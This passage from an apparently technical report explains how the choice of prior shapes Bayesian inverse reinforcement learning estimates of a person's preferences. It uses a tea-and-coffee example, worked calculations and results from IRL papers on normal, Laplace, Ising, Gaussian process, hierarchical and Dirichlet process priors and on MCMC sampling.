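A theorem from 2009, restated in *Modelling Heterogeneity Using Bayesian Structured Sparsity* (2021), covers the general case for one-off choices. In logit models, which have the same exponential form as the Boltzmann model, a flat prior gives a proper posterior exactly when the maximum-likelihood estimate exists and is finite. This condition fails when some combination of the inputs predicts the outcome perfectly, which statisticians call separation. *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic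 and other regression models* (Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues, 2008) describes separation as surprisingly common in applied work. It should be even more common in demonstrations, because a competent demonstrator takes the same action nearly every time.

### Moderate tastes

The normal prior has the bell-shaped density given earlier, with standard deviation sigma. Under this prior, most rewards are moderate, likes and dislikes are equally probable, and very large rewards almost never occur.

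Under the independent normal priors used earlier for tea and coffee, d has variance 2. After five teas, the logarithm of the posterior is, up to a constant,

5 × log p − d² / 4.

The MAP estimate is the point where the slope of this expression is zero:

5 × (1 − p) = d / 2.

The left side is the upward pull of the data, and the right side is the pull of the prior back towards zero. The two sides are equal at d = 1.63, which corresponds to tea on 84% of mornings. For the longer record, solving 48 − 50 × p = d / 2 gives d = 2.64, or tea on 93% of mornings, compared with a maximum-likelihood value of 3.18, or 96%. The prior still has a visible effect after 50 breakfasts because d depends heavily on how rare coffee is, and the record contains only two coffees.

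Designers can judge the variance more easily by translating it into behaviour. With a variance of 2, there is a 95% probability that a person takes tea on between 6% and 94% of mornings, which sounds plausible. With a variance of 100, 62% of people would have a d above 5 or below −5 and would almost always choose the same drink. A wide normal prior is therefore a strong assumption about people, even though designers often choose one out of caution. Gelman and colleagues set their scale similarly. A change of 5 in a quantity like d moves a probability from 1% to 50%, or from 50% to 99%, and they rarely see a single input have a larger effect than that.

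In tasks with many steps, sigma has to be translated into choice probabilities using the Q-values, which add up rewards over time. With gamma at 0.99, a reward of 1 on every step is worth 100 in total. A sigma that suits a single choice of breakfast could therefore imply that people almost never make a mistake in a longer task.

The normal prior misleads when someone's preference is very strong. Suppose a person's true d is 6, so that they take coffee about once in 400 mornings, and the observer sees 50 teas out of 50. With a variance of 2 the MAP estimate is 3.36, which implies coffee once a month. For this reason Gelman and colleagues recommend the Cauchy distribution, whose density falls off much more slowly:

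density(d) = s / (π × (s² + d²)).

With their default scale, s = 2.5, the MAP estimate for the same record is 5.05, or one coffee in about 157 mornings. In their cross-validation on a collection of general statistical datasets, Cauchy priors predicted better than normal or Laplace ones. Given the kind of data used, this result is only suggestive for human values.

Whether a prior centred on zero is neutral depends on the other reward estimates. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses independent normal priors centred on zero, on the grounds that a state about which the observer has little information should carry no inherent reward, which is safer than inferring incentives in places nobody can reach. But if the states a person visited come out at around −2, an unvisited state at 0 looks attractive, and a system planning with these estimates may head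 for it.

In that work's experiments, the true rewards were 1 for a random selection of state-action pairs and 0 for the rest, so a bell-curve prior had the wrong shape. With plenty of data (200 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each), the best method still recovered how much weight each agent gave to the others' rewards, with an error of 0.024 on a scale where random guessing scores 1.

The normal prior is attractive partly because it simplifies computation. If the observer assumes optimal behaviour, the feasible set is defined by linear inequalities, and the logarithm of a normal density is quadratic. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (2012) shows that the MAP estimate is then the solution of a convex quadratic programme, which computers can solve reliably. However, a reward of zero everywhere satisfies all the inequalities and is also the peak of a zero-centred prior,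 so the MAP estimate would imply that the person has no preferences. To avoid this, the designer has to give the prior a different mean or require the demonstrated actions to be better than the alternatives by some margin.

### A few large rewards

The Laplace prior replaces the square with an absolute value:

density(r) = exp(−|r| / b) / (2 × b).

The Laplace prior has variance 2 × b². Ramachandran and Amir offer it as an alternative to the normal prior when most states have rewards near zero. It is the more natural choice in that case because the MAP estimate of a state's reward can be exactly zero.

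We can see why by putting a Laplace prior with b = 1 directly on d, which gives the same variance of 2 as before. This prior pulls d towards zero with a constant strength of 1, however small d is. At d = 0, each tea pulls d upwards with a strength of 1/2. One or two teas therefore cannot overcome the prior, and the MAP estimate stays at exactly 0. After three in a row, it moves to 0.69. Under the normal prior, a single tea moves it to 0.67, because that prior's pull is zero at d = 0 and grows with d.

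| Prior on d | MAP after 5 of 5 | Implied share of tea | MAP after 48 of 50 | Implied share of tea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | none (infinite) | 100% | 3.18 | 96% |
| Uniform from −5 to 5 | 5 | 99% | 3.18 | 96% |
| Cauchy, scale 2.5 | 2.44 | 92% | 2.99 | 95% |
| Normal, variance 2 | 1.63 | 84% | 2.64 | 93% |
| Laplace, variance 2 | 1.39 | 80% | 2.75 | 94% |

The estimates under the normal and Laplace priors change order between the two records because the Laplace prior shrinks weak preferences more than the normal does and strong preferences less. Its pull is stronger than the normal's at a reward of 1.39 and weaker at 2.75. In the short record, the estimates range from 1.39 to infinity, and they differ only because of the prior.

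The Laplace prior assigns zero probability to a reward of exactly zero, even though a designer may pick it because its MAP estimates contain zeros. With a standard deviation of 1, it puts only 13% of states within 0.1 of zero, compared with 8% for a normal prior with the same standard deviation, so neither prior describes a person for whom most states have negligible reward.

Shrinking b does not fix this. Suppose that 10 states out of 1,000 matter, each with a reward of 1. To match the total of 10, the designer would set b to 0.01, but then the probability that a given state's reward exceeds 1 in absolute value is exp(−100). The prior spreads the total over all 1,000 states and practically rules out the true rewards.

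*Bayesian linear regression with sparse priors* (2014) makes a related criticism of the Laplace prior in ordinary regression. The lasso, a popular method that penalises the absolute values of the coefficients, returns the peak of the posterior under this prior. That estimate works well, but the paper calls the full posterior "a useless object". It studies an alternative that gives each coefficient some probability of being exactly zero and applies a Laplace prior only to the nonzero ones. A designer who wants to use the posterior's uncertainty as well as its peak should consider the same construction for rewards.

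### Goals and everything else

For planning tasks, Ramachandran and Amir expect most states to have low rewards and a few goal states to have high ones. They suggest a Beta distribution with a peak at each end of the range. Writing x for r / Rmax, the density is

density(r) = 1 / (π × Rmax × √(x × (1 − x))) for r between 0 and Rmax.

Under this prior, most states are either goals or close to worthless. That may suit a courier, whose job is to reach particular addresses, but it is a poor fit for the breakfast example because many people like both drinks to some degree.

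Even for the courier, this formula doesn't match the description "a few goal states". It is symmetric, so it puts as many states in the top tenth of the range as in the bottom tenth, 20% in each. In a town with 1,000 locations, the observer would expect about 200 destinations. The general Beta density is proportional to x^(a − 1) × (1 − x)^(b − 1), and the formula above sets both a and b to 1/2. Setting a to 0.1 and b to 0.9 puts 78% of states in the bottom tenth and 1.4% in the top tenth, which is much closer to the description.

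The peaks also make a MAP estimate meaningless under this prior. The density is infinite at 0 and at Rmax, so the posterior density is infinite for any reward function that gives even one state a reward of 0 or Rmax, provided the other states' rewards are possible. The designer has to use averages or samples from the posterior instead.

*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) replaces an earlier product of Beta priors with a Dirichlet prior, under which the rewards are never negative and sum to 1. One stated advantage is that fixing the sum separates the reward function from the rationality coefficient, because an observer can't scale up all the rewards together.

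### Penalties that act as priors

Many IRL algorithms never mention a prior. They search for the reward function that maximises a score,

fit(D, R) − penalty(R),

where the penalty, or regulariser, discourages reward functions the designer considers implausible. Taking the exponential of the score gives exp(fit) × exp(−penalty). If the first factor serves as a likelihood and the second as a prior, the reward function with the best score is the MAP estimate. Each common penalty then corresponds to one of the priors above:

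- lambda times the sum of squared rewards gives a normal prior with variance 1 / (2 × lambda);
- lambda times the sum of absolute rewards gives a Laplace prior with b = 1 / lambda;
- a fixed range with no penalty inside it gives a uniform prior.

Choi and Kim used this idea in 2011 to reinterpret five earlier algorithms. They replaced the Boltzmann likelihood with the more general exp(beta × f), where f measures how well a reward function fits the demonstrations.

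| Algorithm | What f measures | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's method for sampled trajectories | How far the demonstrator's total reward falls short of the best possible | Uniform |
| Maximum margin planning, without its loss function | The same shortfall, or its square | Normal |
| MWAL, a game-theoretic method | The smallest advantage of the optimal policy over the demonstrator on any one feature | Uniform |
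| Policy matching | The squared difference between predicted and observed choice frequencies | Uniform |
| Maximum entropy | The log-probability of the recorded paths | Uniform |

Four of the five algorithms have a uniform prior. Their users therefore face the problems described above, including estimates that reach the bound when the record is one-sided. These users probably do not think of the bound as a belief about the demonstrator.

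The equivalence holds only for the peak of the posterior. For most of these algorithms, with the exception of maximum entropy, exp(beta × f) is not a true probability of the demonstrations, because it is not constrained to sum to one over all the demonstrations a person might have produced. Combining it with the matching prior therefore doesn't give a valid measure of uncertainty about what someone values.

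The first row of the table is easy to confuse with an older theorem. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* contains one method for an observer who has only sampled trajectories and another for an observer who knows the whole policy. Choi and Kim match the first method to a uniform prior, whereas Ramachandran and Amir matched the second to a Laplace prior in 2007.

The Laplace prior comes from a penalty that favours reward functions with few nonzero values. The method subtracts lambda times the sum of the absolute rewards from the margin it maximises (Brown University lecture slides, 2024). Raising lambda makes the estimated reward function simpler, with nonzero values in fewer states (*Learning from humans*, The Gradient).

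Ramachandran and Amir left out the proof of their theorem for lack of space. The match is looser under this report's Boltzmann model. In that model, an action's log-probability approaches zero as its margin grows, so extra margin eventually stops improving the fit, whereas it always counts toward Ng and Russell's objective.

### A test with the right prior

Choi and Kim also measured how much a good prior helps. They built square gridworlds in which an agent can move in four directions but goes in a random direction 30% of the time. They divided each grid into regions and gave each region a weight, which was the reward for every cell in it. The weights came from a normal distribution with mean zero and a stated variance of 0.1. The algorithms received 10 demonstrations of 50 steps each.

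The most useful comparison is between two MAP estimates with the same Boltzmann likelihood, one using a uniform prior and the other using the normal distribution that generated the true weights. Weight error is the distance between the true and estimated weights. Policy loss is the value lost, under the true weights, by planning with the estimated ones. All figures are averages over 10 sets of demonstrations.

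| Grid | Weights | Weight error, uniform | Weight error, normal | Policy loss, uniform | Policy loss, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 × 24 | 36 | 4.45 | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 24 × 24 | 144 | 8.46 | 1.30 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| 24 × 24 | 576 | 13.87 | 2.40 | 1.06 | 0.40 |
| 32 × 32 | 64 | 5.68 | 0.94 | 1.63 | 0.41 |
| 32 × 32 | 256 | 10.50 | 1.62 | 1.34 | 0.77 |
| 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 18.21 | 3.17 | 2.17 | 0.87 |

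With 36 weights, the normal prior cut the weight error by four fifths and left the policy loss about the same. This is possible because tripling every weight, or adding the same amount to all of them, can make the weight error large without changing how the weights compare or which policy is best. With few weights, 500 recorded steps were apparently enough to get the comparisons right under either prior.

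In the other five settings the normal prior also improved the policy, and in three of them it cut the loss by more than half. When there are many weights, the demonstrations leave most of them undetermined. A uniform prior lets those weights take any value in the range, and some of them will give a high reward to a worthless region.

At a variance of 0.1, an observer who ignored the demonstrations and guessed zero for all 36 weights would have an error of about 1.9, less than half the uniform prior's 4.45. With 1,024 weights, guessing zero would give an error of about 10, and it is hard to see how 500 steps could reduce that to the normal prior's 3.17. If 0.1 was really the standard deviation, guessing zero would give 3.2, and the normal prior did little for the weight error in the largest grids beyond pulling the estimates towards zero. The lower policy loss would still be a real gain.

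On either reading, the normal prior had an advantage because Choi and Kim knew the distribution that had produced the weights, which no designer knows for real people. Their result is best read as an estimate of how much a correct prior helps. It doesn't show how well a normal prior would do with the wrong variance, or for a person with a few strong goals. Ramachandran and Amir had already tested one mismatch by drawing rewards from a normal distribution and inferring them with a uniform prior. Their method still beat Ng and Russell's on both reward error and policy loss, so a method with a wrong prior can improve on an older heuristic.

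Researchers still test their methods on rewards drawn from the prior. Bajgar and colleagues drew a reward for each state of 100 small gridworlds from a normal distribution, and 89% of the true rewards fell inside the 90% intervals of their reference sampler. When the prior matches the distribution that generated the rewards, exact 90% intervals contain the true reward 90% of the time on average, whatever that distribution is. The 89% figure is therefore good evidence that the computation works, but not evidence that people's values are normally distributed.

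In Choi and Kim's second experiment, a simulated car race, they wrote the prior by hand, knowing only that the driver wanted to reach the finish. This is closer to a designer's real position. The weight on the goal had a normal prior with mean 1, and the other four weights, for leaving the track and for three levels of speed, had priors with mean 0. All the variances were 1. For a driver who liked speed a little, the MAP estimate of the goal weight was 1.00, matching both the true value and the prior mean. The weight on high speed was estimated at 0.29, almost three times its true value of 0.10, and the weight on leaving the track at −0.19, although the driver was indifferent to it. A car planning with these weights took about 25 steps to finish, compared with the driver's 20.

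## Writing a prior that links states, tasks and people

Suppose an observer has watched someone choose lunch at one café for years and now has to order for them at another, where every dish is different. The person's past choices give some evidence about dishes they could have ordered but never did, but none about dishes that were never on the menu. If the prior treats the dishes' rewards as independent, the posterior on the new dishes' rewards therefore stays equal to the prior.

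A prior that links rewards can carry information to the new menu. Let the rewards of stew and soup have a joint normal prior, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let rho be their correlation. Once the observer knows that stew is worth x to this person, the reward of soup is normal with

mean = rho × x and variance = 1 − rho².

If the correlation rho is 0.6 and stew is worth 2, the observer expects soup to be worth 1.2, with variance 0.64. The person never had the chance to order soup, so this estimate is only as reliable as the designer's choice of rho. With 1,000 states there are 499,500 pairs, too many for a designer to set each correlation by hand. Structured priors instead use a rule to determine which rewards are correlated.

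### Linking neighbouring states

The Ising prior takes its name from a physical model of magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with its neighbours. Ramachandran and Amir used it for adventure games. A state in these games is a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the player has the key and whether the door is locked, and neighbouring states differ in one fact. Neighbours often have similar rewards, since a locked door no longer matters once the player has the treasure. The printed formula is

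P(R) = exp(−J × sum of R(s) × R(s′) over neighbouring pairs − H × sum of R(s) over states) / Z,

where Z makes the total probability 1.

A positive J makes neighbours less likely to agree. If two neighbours can only have rewards of 1 or −1 and H is 0, the probability that they agree is 1 / (1 + exp(2 × J)), which is 27% when J is 0.5 and 73% when J is −0.5. A designer who wants neighbours to agree must therefore make J negative, or drop the minus sign as physicists usually do. Similarly, a positive H makes negative rewards more probable.

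Ramachandran and Amir filled simulated dungeons with objects from a common-sense knowledge base and compared the Ising prior with uniform and normal priors. The Ising prior gave clearly lower reward error, so their experiments presumably used the coupling sign that favours similar rewards in neighbouring states.

The Ising prior has another flaw when rewards can take any value in a range. With J negative, it gives two neighbouring states with rewards of 1 a higher density than two with rewards of 0.1, although both pairs agree perfectly. The prior therefore pushes rewards towards the limits of the range, and it is improper if the range has no limits.

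Penalising squared differences avoids this. Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, studies agents that train before anyone gives them a task, and so need a prior over the tasks they might get. One of the proposed priors is

P(R) ∝ exp(−½ × [average of (R(s) − R(s′))² + kappa × average of R(s)²]).

The first average runs over successive states in a dataset of movements through the environment, and the second over all states in that dataset. Expanding the square gives a −2 × R(s) × R(s′) term, which is the Ising coupling with the right sign, plus squared terms that keep the rewards moderate. Kappa is a small positive number. Without it, adding a constant to every reward would leave the prior density unchanged, and the prior would be improper, like the flat prior. If the demonstrations contain no evidence about a room between two rooms worth 2 and 1, its expected reward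 is close to 1.5.

Ollivier calls this the Dirichlet prior, but it is unrelated to the Dirichlet distribution over rewards that sum to 1. It assumes that places one step apart have similar value. A cliff edge is one step from a safe path, so an observer with this prior will expect the two to be about equally good unless the demonstrations show the person steering away from the edge.

Rewards can also be linked so that a high value in one place makes high values elsewhere less likely. Under Ollivier's goal-reaching prior, exactly one state has a reward, so evidence that someone is walking to the bakery counts against every other destination. A more general version picks k states at random, gives each a random positive or negative weight, and leaves every other state at exactly zero, which a Laplace prior cannot do. If the weights are normally distributed and suitably scaled, this prior approaches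 an independent normal prior as k grows. Ollivier suggests mixing several of these priors, because nobody knows the real distribution of tasks.

### Linking states through features

Many IRL methods describe each state and action by a list of features and make the reward a weighted sum of them:

R(s, a) = w1 × f1(s, a) + w2 × f2(s, a) + … + wD × fD(s, a).

The designer then needs a prior only on the D weights. If the weights are independent and normal with variance sigma², the covariance between two rewards is sigma² times the sum of the products of their features. For yes-or-no features, this is sigma² times the number of features they both have. If stew is hot, salty and meaty, and soup is hot and salty, their rewards have a correlation of 2 / √(3 × 2), or 0.82. An observer who has learned the weights can calculate the reward of any new dish from its features.

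Restricting rewards to weighted sums of features makes the prior's support much smaller. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) simulates a driver who likes to go fast but slows down near police cars. Suppose driving fast is worth 1 on a clear road and −1 near police, and driving slowly is worth 0 in both places. In a weighted sum of the features "fast" and "police nearby", switching from slow to fast changes the reward by the same amount whether or not police are near. The true rewards require it to add 1 on a clear road and subtract 1 near police, so no choice of weights produces them and they lie outside the prior's support.

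A feature for "fast and police nearby" would solve the problem, if the designer thought of it. In *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim start from simple features and infer which combinations of this kind the reward depends on.

### Linking similar states with a kernel

A Gaussian process drops the weighted sum and keeps only the idea that similar states have similar rewards. Under this prior, the rewards of any set of states have a joint normal distribution, and a function called the kernel gives the covariance of each pair. Levine and colleagues use

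k(s, s′) = sigma² × exp(−½ × sum over features i of lambda_i × (f_i(s) − f_i(s′))²).

Lambda_i sets how much feature i matters. If there is a single feature, sigma² and lambda are both 1, and the observer knows that one state has a reward of 2, then a state whose feature differs by 1 has an expected reward of 1.21. The expected reward falls to 0.27 at a difference of 2 and to 0.02 at a difference of 3. Known rewards therefore inform predictions for similar states, while predictions for very different states approach the prior's mean of zero and its full variance.

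Levine and colleagues learn the lambdas along with the rewards, so the designer doesn't need to know in advance which features matter. Learning both allows a degenerate solution in which every reward shrinks to zero while the prior narrows around zero. The prior density then grows without limit, so the best-scoring answer is a person with no preferences. To prevent this, they add a second prior, on the kernel's settings, that penalises kernels under which one state's reward completely determines another's.

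In the main test, coloured objects lay on a 32-by-32 grid. The true reward was positive near both of two particular colours, negative near only the first, and zero elsewhere. Given at least 16 paths of eight steps, the method consistently learned rewards that worked as well as the true ones, and adding irrelevant colours did little harm. Linear methods did worse, even with a Laplace prior on the weights. On the simulated highway, the method did modestly better than earlier methods on the roads used for learning and much better on new roads, where it matters whether the reward uses the right features.

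Levine and colleagues say they chose tasks that are hard for linear methods, and would expect little difference between their method and linear ones where good features are already known. Their kernel favours rewards that change smoothly, but a rule that applies only within a fixed distance of a police car makes the reward change abruptly. They had to stretch the feature scale around such changes, which made the search more likely to stop at a poor solution.

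Distances between raw images mean little, so a kernel on pixels would be a poor prior. Bajgar and colleagues use a neural network to turn each state and action into a short list of coordinates, then apply the kernel to those coordinates. They do this for Q-values in their approximation to the posterior, but a designer could build a prior on rewards the same way.

### Linking moments in time

A person's rewards can also change during a task. Someone might explore a park, get thirsty and look for water, then head home. Shehab and colleagues use two alternative priors to reduce the extra ambiguity this creates.

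The first is sparsity, which here means that rewards rarely change. Among all the sequences of reward functions that fit the behaviour, they pick one with the fewest steps t at which R_(t+1) differs from R_t. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the task, extending each stretch for as long as a single reward function can explain it before starting another. They proved that this gives the minimum number of changes.

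The second is low rank, which means that the reward at every step mixes the same few features in changing proportions:

R_t = alpha_(1,t) × u_1 + … + alpha_(K,t) × u_K.

The designer doesn't have to supply the features u. If the reward functions for all the time steps form the columns of a matrix, the smallest number of features that can produce the matrix is its rank. Minimising the rank is hard, so Shehab and colleagues instead minimise the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. The nuclear norm substitutes for rank in the same way that a sum of absolute values substitutes for the number of nonzero rewards. A nuclear norm penalty with weight lambda would correspond to a prior with density proportional to exp(−lambda × nuclear norm).

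The sparsity method needed a lot of data. On a 5-by-5 grid with 50 time steps and five true changes, it found an average of 1.1 changes from 200,000 recorded paths, 3.5 from a million, and all five from eight million. No one will record a person that many times. With realistic amounts of data, the method would miss changes, so this prior would make people's values look steadier than they are.

The test of the low-rank prior was whether rewards learned from a complete policy in one grid could predict behaviour in another with added barriers. The predictions had an average log-probability of −1.2516, close to the −1.2495 of the true rewards. Repeating the old policy scored −1.2851, and two earlier IRL methods scored −1.3236 and −1.3546. A reward learned with the wrong structure can therefore predict behaviour worse than repeating the old policy. The low-rank assumption was correct in this test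 because the true rewards had exactly two features.

### Learning the prior from many people

A designer with records from many people can learn part of the prior from them. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf describe how in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*. They use a hierarchical model, in which the prior itself is uncertain:

psi ~ eta

R_m ~ psi, for each person m

D_m ~ P(D | R_m), for each person m.

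The designer chooses the hyperprior eta, a distribution over possible priors. Each person's reward function R_m is drawn from the same unknown prior psi and produces their demonstrations D_m through the choice model. One person's demonstrations change beliefs about psi, and therefore about everyone else's reward function. The same model works for one person doing several tasks.

In simulations with one 50-step demonstration per task, the hierarchical model led to better policies than a model with a single reward function for all tasks. Its advantage grew with the number of tasks, while the single-reward model slowly got worse. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf generated the rewards from a hierarchical model of the same form, which favours their method.

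### A customer seen once

The tea and coffee example shows how strongly a shared prior can affect an estimate for one person. As before, d is the reward of tea minus the reward of coffee, and beta is 1. Suppose the observer has learned from earlier customers that d is normally distributed with mean 2, so the average customer takes tea on 88% of mornings. A new customer comes in once and takes coffee.

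Let v be the variance of d across customers and p the new customer's probability of choosing tea. The logarithm of the posterior is log(1 − p) − (d − 2)² / (2 × v), up to a constant, and its slope is zero where

d = 2 − v × p.

After n coffees in a row, the last term becomes n × v × p. The first row of the table shows the zero-centred normal prior, which uses no information from other customers.

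| Prior on d | MAP after one coffee | Implied share of tea | MAP after ten coffees | Implied share of tea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, variance 2 | −0.67 | 34% | −2.13 | 11% |
| Mean 2, variance 0.25 | 1.79 | 86% | 0.46 | 61% |
| Mean 2, variance 1 | 1.23 | 77% | −0.90 | 29% |
| Mean 2, variance 4 | 0.00 | 50% | −2.15 | 10% |

With a variance of 1, using data from the other customers moves the estimate from −0.67 to 1.23, 71% of the way to the group average. The observer concludes that someone who has only chosen coffee prefers tea. That is reasonable, because even the average tea drinker here chooses coffee about one morning in eight.

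The result depends heavily on v, which the observer must also learn from the earlier customers. If they were few or unusually alike, the estimate of v can be too small. With v at 0.25, the observer still predicts tea on 61% of mornings after seeing a customer order ten coffees in a row, although a customer who chose tea that often would order ten coffees in a row less than once in 10,000 times.

### A starting point that acts as a prior

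When a neural network computes the reward, a designer has no good way to write a prior over its weights. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learn a starting point for the weights instead. For each of many training tasks, they begin at the weights theta, take a gradient step to fit a few demonstrations, and measure the error on other demonstrations of the same task. They then choose theta to minimise the total:

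sum over tasks of L_test(theta − step × gradient of L_train(theta)).

L_train and L_test are the negative log-likelihoods of the two sets of demonstrations. For a new task, the method starts from theta and takes a few gradient steps. It still runs IRL on the new demonstrations, unlike networks trained on pairs of behaviour and reward.

Stopping after a few steps keeps the weights near theta, much as a prior centred on theta would. Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, make this precise for linear models with squared error. In the case of a single weight w, let the loss be ½ × h × (w − w_fit)², where w_fit is the value that fits the demonstrations best. Each gradient step multiplies the distance to w_fit by (1 − step × h), so after k steps the fraction (1 − step × h)^k remains. A MAP estimate under a normal prior with mean theta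 and variance q leaves the fraction 1 / (1 + h × q). The two are equal when

q = ((1 − step × h)^(−k) − 1) / h.

With h at 1 and a step size of 0.1, five steps match a prior variance of 0.69 and 20 steps match 7.2, so taking more steps amounts to using a weaker prior. The variance depends on h, which comes from the demonstrations, whereas a true prior would be fixed before anyone saw them. Xu and colleagues call the match a coarse approximation for deep networks.

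The experiments used simulated houses, where an agent had to find an object or carry it somewhere, with five demonstrations per task. After adapting to the demonstrations for new tasks in familiar houses, the agent succeeded 77% of the time if it started from the learned weights and 65% if it started from random ones. Before adapting, it succeeded only 21% of the time with the learned weights. The learned weights were therefore a poor guess at any particular task, but a good starting point for adaptation.

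Xu and colleagues also tried weights trained for the best average performance across the training tasks, which reached 61%, worse than random weights. Averaging over tasks with different goals can evidently give a worse prior than using no other tasks. In a second test, a navigation game, learning from scratch caught up with the learned starting point at around 20 demonstrations.

### Letting the number of kinds of people grow

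The normal prior for café customers assumed that tastes cluster around one average. Suppose instead that 90% of customers have a d of 3 and 10% have a d of −3. A normal prior with the same mean and variance (2.4 and 3.24) describes almost no customer correctly. After a new customer takes one coffee, the MAP estimate under this prior implies tea on 61% of mornings. An observer who knew about the two kinds of customer would be 69% sure that the customer is a coffee drinker, and would predict tea on 33% of mornings. After a second coffee, the prediction falls to 42% under the normal prior and to 7% for the observer.

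A mixture prior allows for separate kinds, but the designer rarely knows how many there are. Choi and Kim, in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (2012), use a Dirichlet process, which leaves the number open. After M records, the prior for the next one is

- kind k, with probability n_k / (alpha + M), where n_k is the number of earlier records of that kind;
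- a new kind, with probability alpha / (alpha + M), with rewards drawn from a base prior such as independent normals.

The concentration parameter, alpha, controls how readily new kinds appear. With alpha at 1, the expected number of kinds is about 3 among 10 records, 5 among 100 and 7 or 8 among 1,000. All records of one kind share the same reward function, whereas in the hierarchical normal model each person's reward function is at least slightly different.

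In a driving simulation with three drivers and three records of each, Choi and Kim found 3.1 kinds on average. Planning with the learned rewards lost 0.36 in value, compared with 0.52 when they analysed each record separately. For a new record from one of the drivers, the losses were 0.30 and 0.41.

They also recorded four styles of play in a Mario game, three times each, and the method sorted the twelve records into five groups. It put one of the coin collector's records with the expert's and split the records of a player who liked killing enemies into two groups. In a gridworld test with few records per person, grouping the records worked little better than treating them separately, because each record contained too little evidence to show which others it belonged with.

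Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, found a different limit. They scored the groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one. With two kinds of simulated expert, one drawn to red objects and the other to blue, the method scored 1. With three kinds, it found the right number of kinds but scored only 0.58. The grid had no blue objects, so the experts drawn to blue were only avoiding red and often behaved like the third kind. On another grid with all the relevant colours, the method scored 0.48 because the paths still overlapped. Changing alpha did not help. If two kinds of people behave alike in the recorded environment, no setting of the prior can reliably separate their records.

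Splitting the work across eight processors made the method almost five times as fast as on one, but the score fell from 0.80 to 0.14 in runs with two kinds of expert. Each processor adjusted its own copy of the reward weights, and the program merged two groups only if their weights agreed to within a millionth, so small differences made it count the same kind of expert several times. Katupilla and Lakshminath propose having a single process update the weights, which would not change the prior.

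### When pooling misrepresents a minority

Pooling uses some people's records to estimate other people's values. It usually reduces the average error, but it works worst for people who differ from the majority and have short records. A single-peaked prior pulls them towards an average that may match nobody's values, as it did with the coffee drinkers.

A Dirichlet process avoids that average, but its starting probabilities for each new person still depend on how common each kind of person is in the records. If coffee drinkers make up 1% of the records, a new customer who takes coffee once has a 17% probability of being one, and a second coffee raises it to 80%. If they make up 10%, one coffee raises it to 69%. These starting probabilities are right if the records are a fair sample of future customers. If coffee drinkers mostly go elsewhere, or declined to be recorded, the observer will be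 too slow to recognise them.

More data from the person eventually corrects these errors, except in the part of the reward function that their behaviour never reveals. Suppose most earlier customers took coffee when the only alternative was nothing. A learner using the shared prior will infer the same preference for a new customer who dislikes coffee but has only ever chosen between coffee and tea. Offering that customer a choice between coffee and nothing could reveal the mistake in a few mornings.

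## Computing the posterior when the prior is a formula

In the breakfast example, an observer can plot the posterior by hand because there is only one unknown number and its likelihood takes one line to compute. Larger tasks can have too many reward functions to list. An 8-by-8 grid with ten possible reward levels per cell has 10^64. Checking each candidate also takes more computation, because the prior gives a density for rewards but the Boltzmann likelihood depends on Q-values. The observer therefore has to solve a planning problem for each candidate before computing its likelihood. Changing one state's reward can change the Q-values in every state from which the person could reach it.

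Chan and van der Schaar (2021) point out in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that planning for a single reward function can take hours when it involves training a deep network, and that a sampling method may have to repeat this planning thousands of times.

### PolicyWalk

Ramachandran and Amir introduced the first algorithm for this problem, PolicyWalk. It is a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, which moves at random from one reward function to another. The rule for accepting moves ensures that, in the long run, the time spent at each reward function is proportional to its posterior probability. The steps are:

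1. Start at a random reward function on a grid with a fixed spacing, and find its optimal policy.
2. Pick a neighbouring reward function on the grid at random.
3. Compute the Q-values of the current policy under the new rewards.
4. If some action now looks better than the policy's own choice, improve the policy until it is optimal again.
5. Move to the new reward function with the probability given below. Otherwise stay, and count the current one again.

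Steps 3 and 4 avoid most of the planning. For a fixed policy, the Q-values are weighted sums of the rewards, so the algorithm only has to solve linear equations. A small change in rewards usually changes the optimal policy little or not at all, so a few rounds of improvement from the old policy are enough.

The prior enters in step 5. The probability of moving from R to R′ is the smaller of 1 and

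[P(D | R′) × P(R′)] / [P(D | R) × P(R)].

Suppose the chain is at d = 2 after five teas out of five, and the proposal is d = 3. The likelihood ratio is 1.48 in favour of moving. The prior can overrule it:

| Prior on d | Density at 3 divided by density at 2 | Probability of moving |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from −5 to 5 | 1 | 100% |
| Cauchy, scale 2.5 | 0.67 | 99% |
| Laplace, variance 2 | 0.37 | 54% |
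| Normal, variance 2 | 0.29 | 42% |

Constants cancel in this ratio, which makes the Ising prior usable even though its Z is a sum over every possible reward function.

Ramachandran and Amir proved that, under a uniform prior, the number of steps the chain needs to converge grows with the square of the number of states. The proof requires Rmax to shrink in inverse proportion to the number of states. They say this condition is harmless because the designer can rescale the rewards afterwards without changing the optimal policy, but rescaling changes the Boltzmann probabilities. With 100 states, Rmax at 1/100, gamma at 0.9 and beta at 1, every Q-value lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so the best action is at most 1.22 times as likely as the worst. Raising beta to compensate makes the bound on the number of steps grow exponentially with the number of states, so in large environments the guarantee covers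 only people who choose almost at random.

### Planning in advance

Another option is to do the planning before sampling starts. In *KD-BIRL*, Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023) assume the observer has demonstrations from several training tasks whose reward functions are known. To estimate the likelihood of a new candidate reward function, they average the behaviour in these tasks, giving more weight to tasks whose reward functions are similar to the candidate. They then combine this estimate with a uniform or normal prior.

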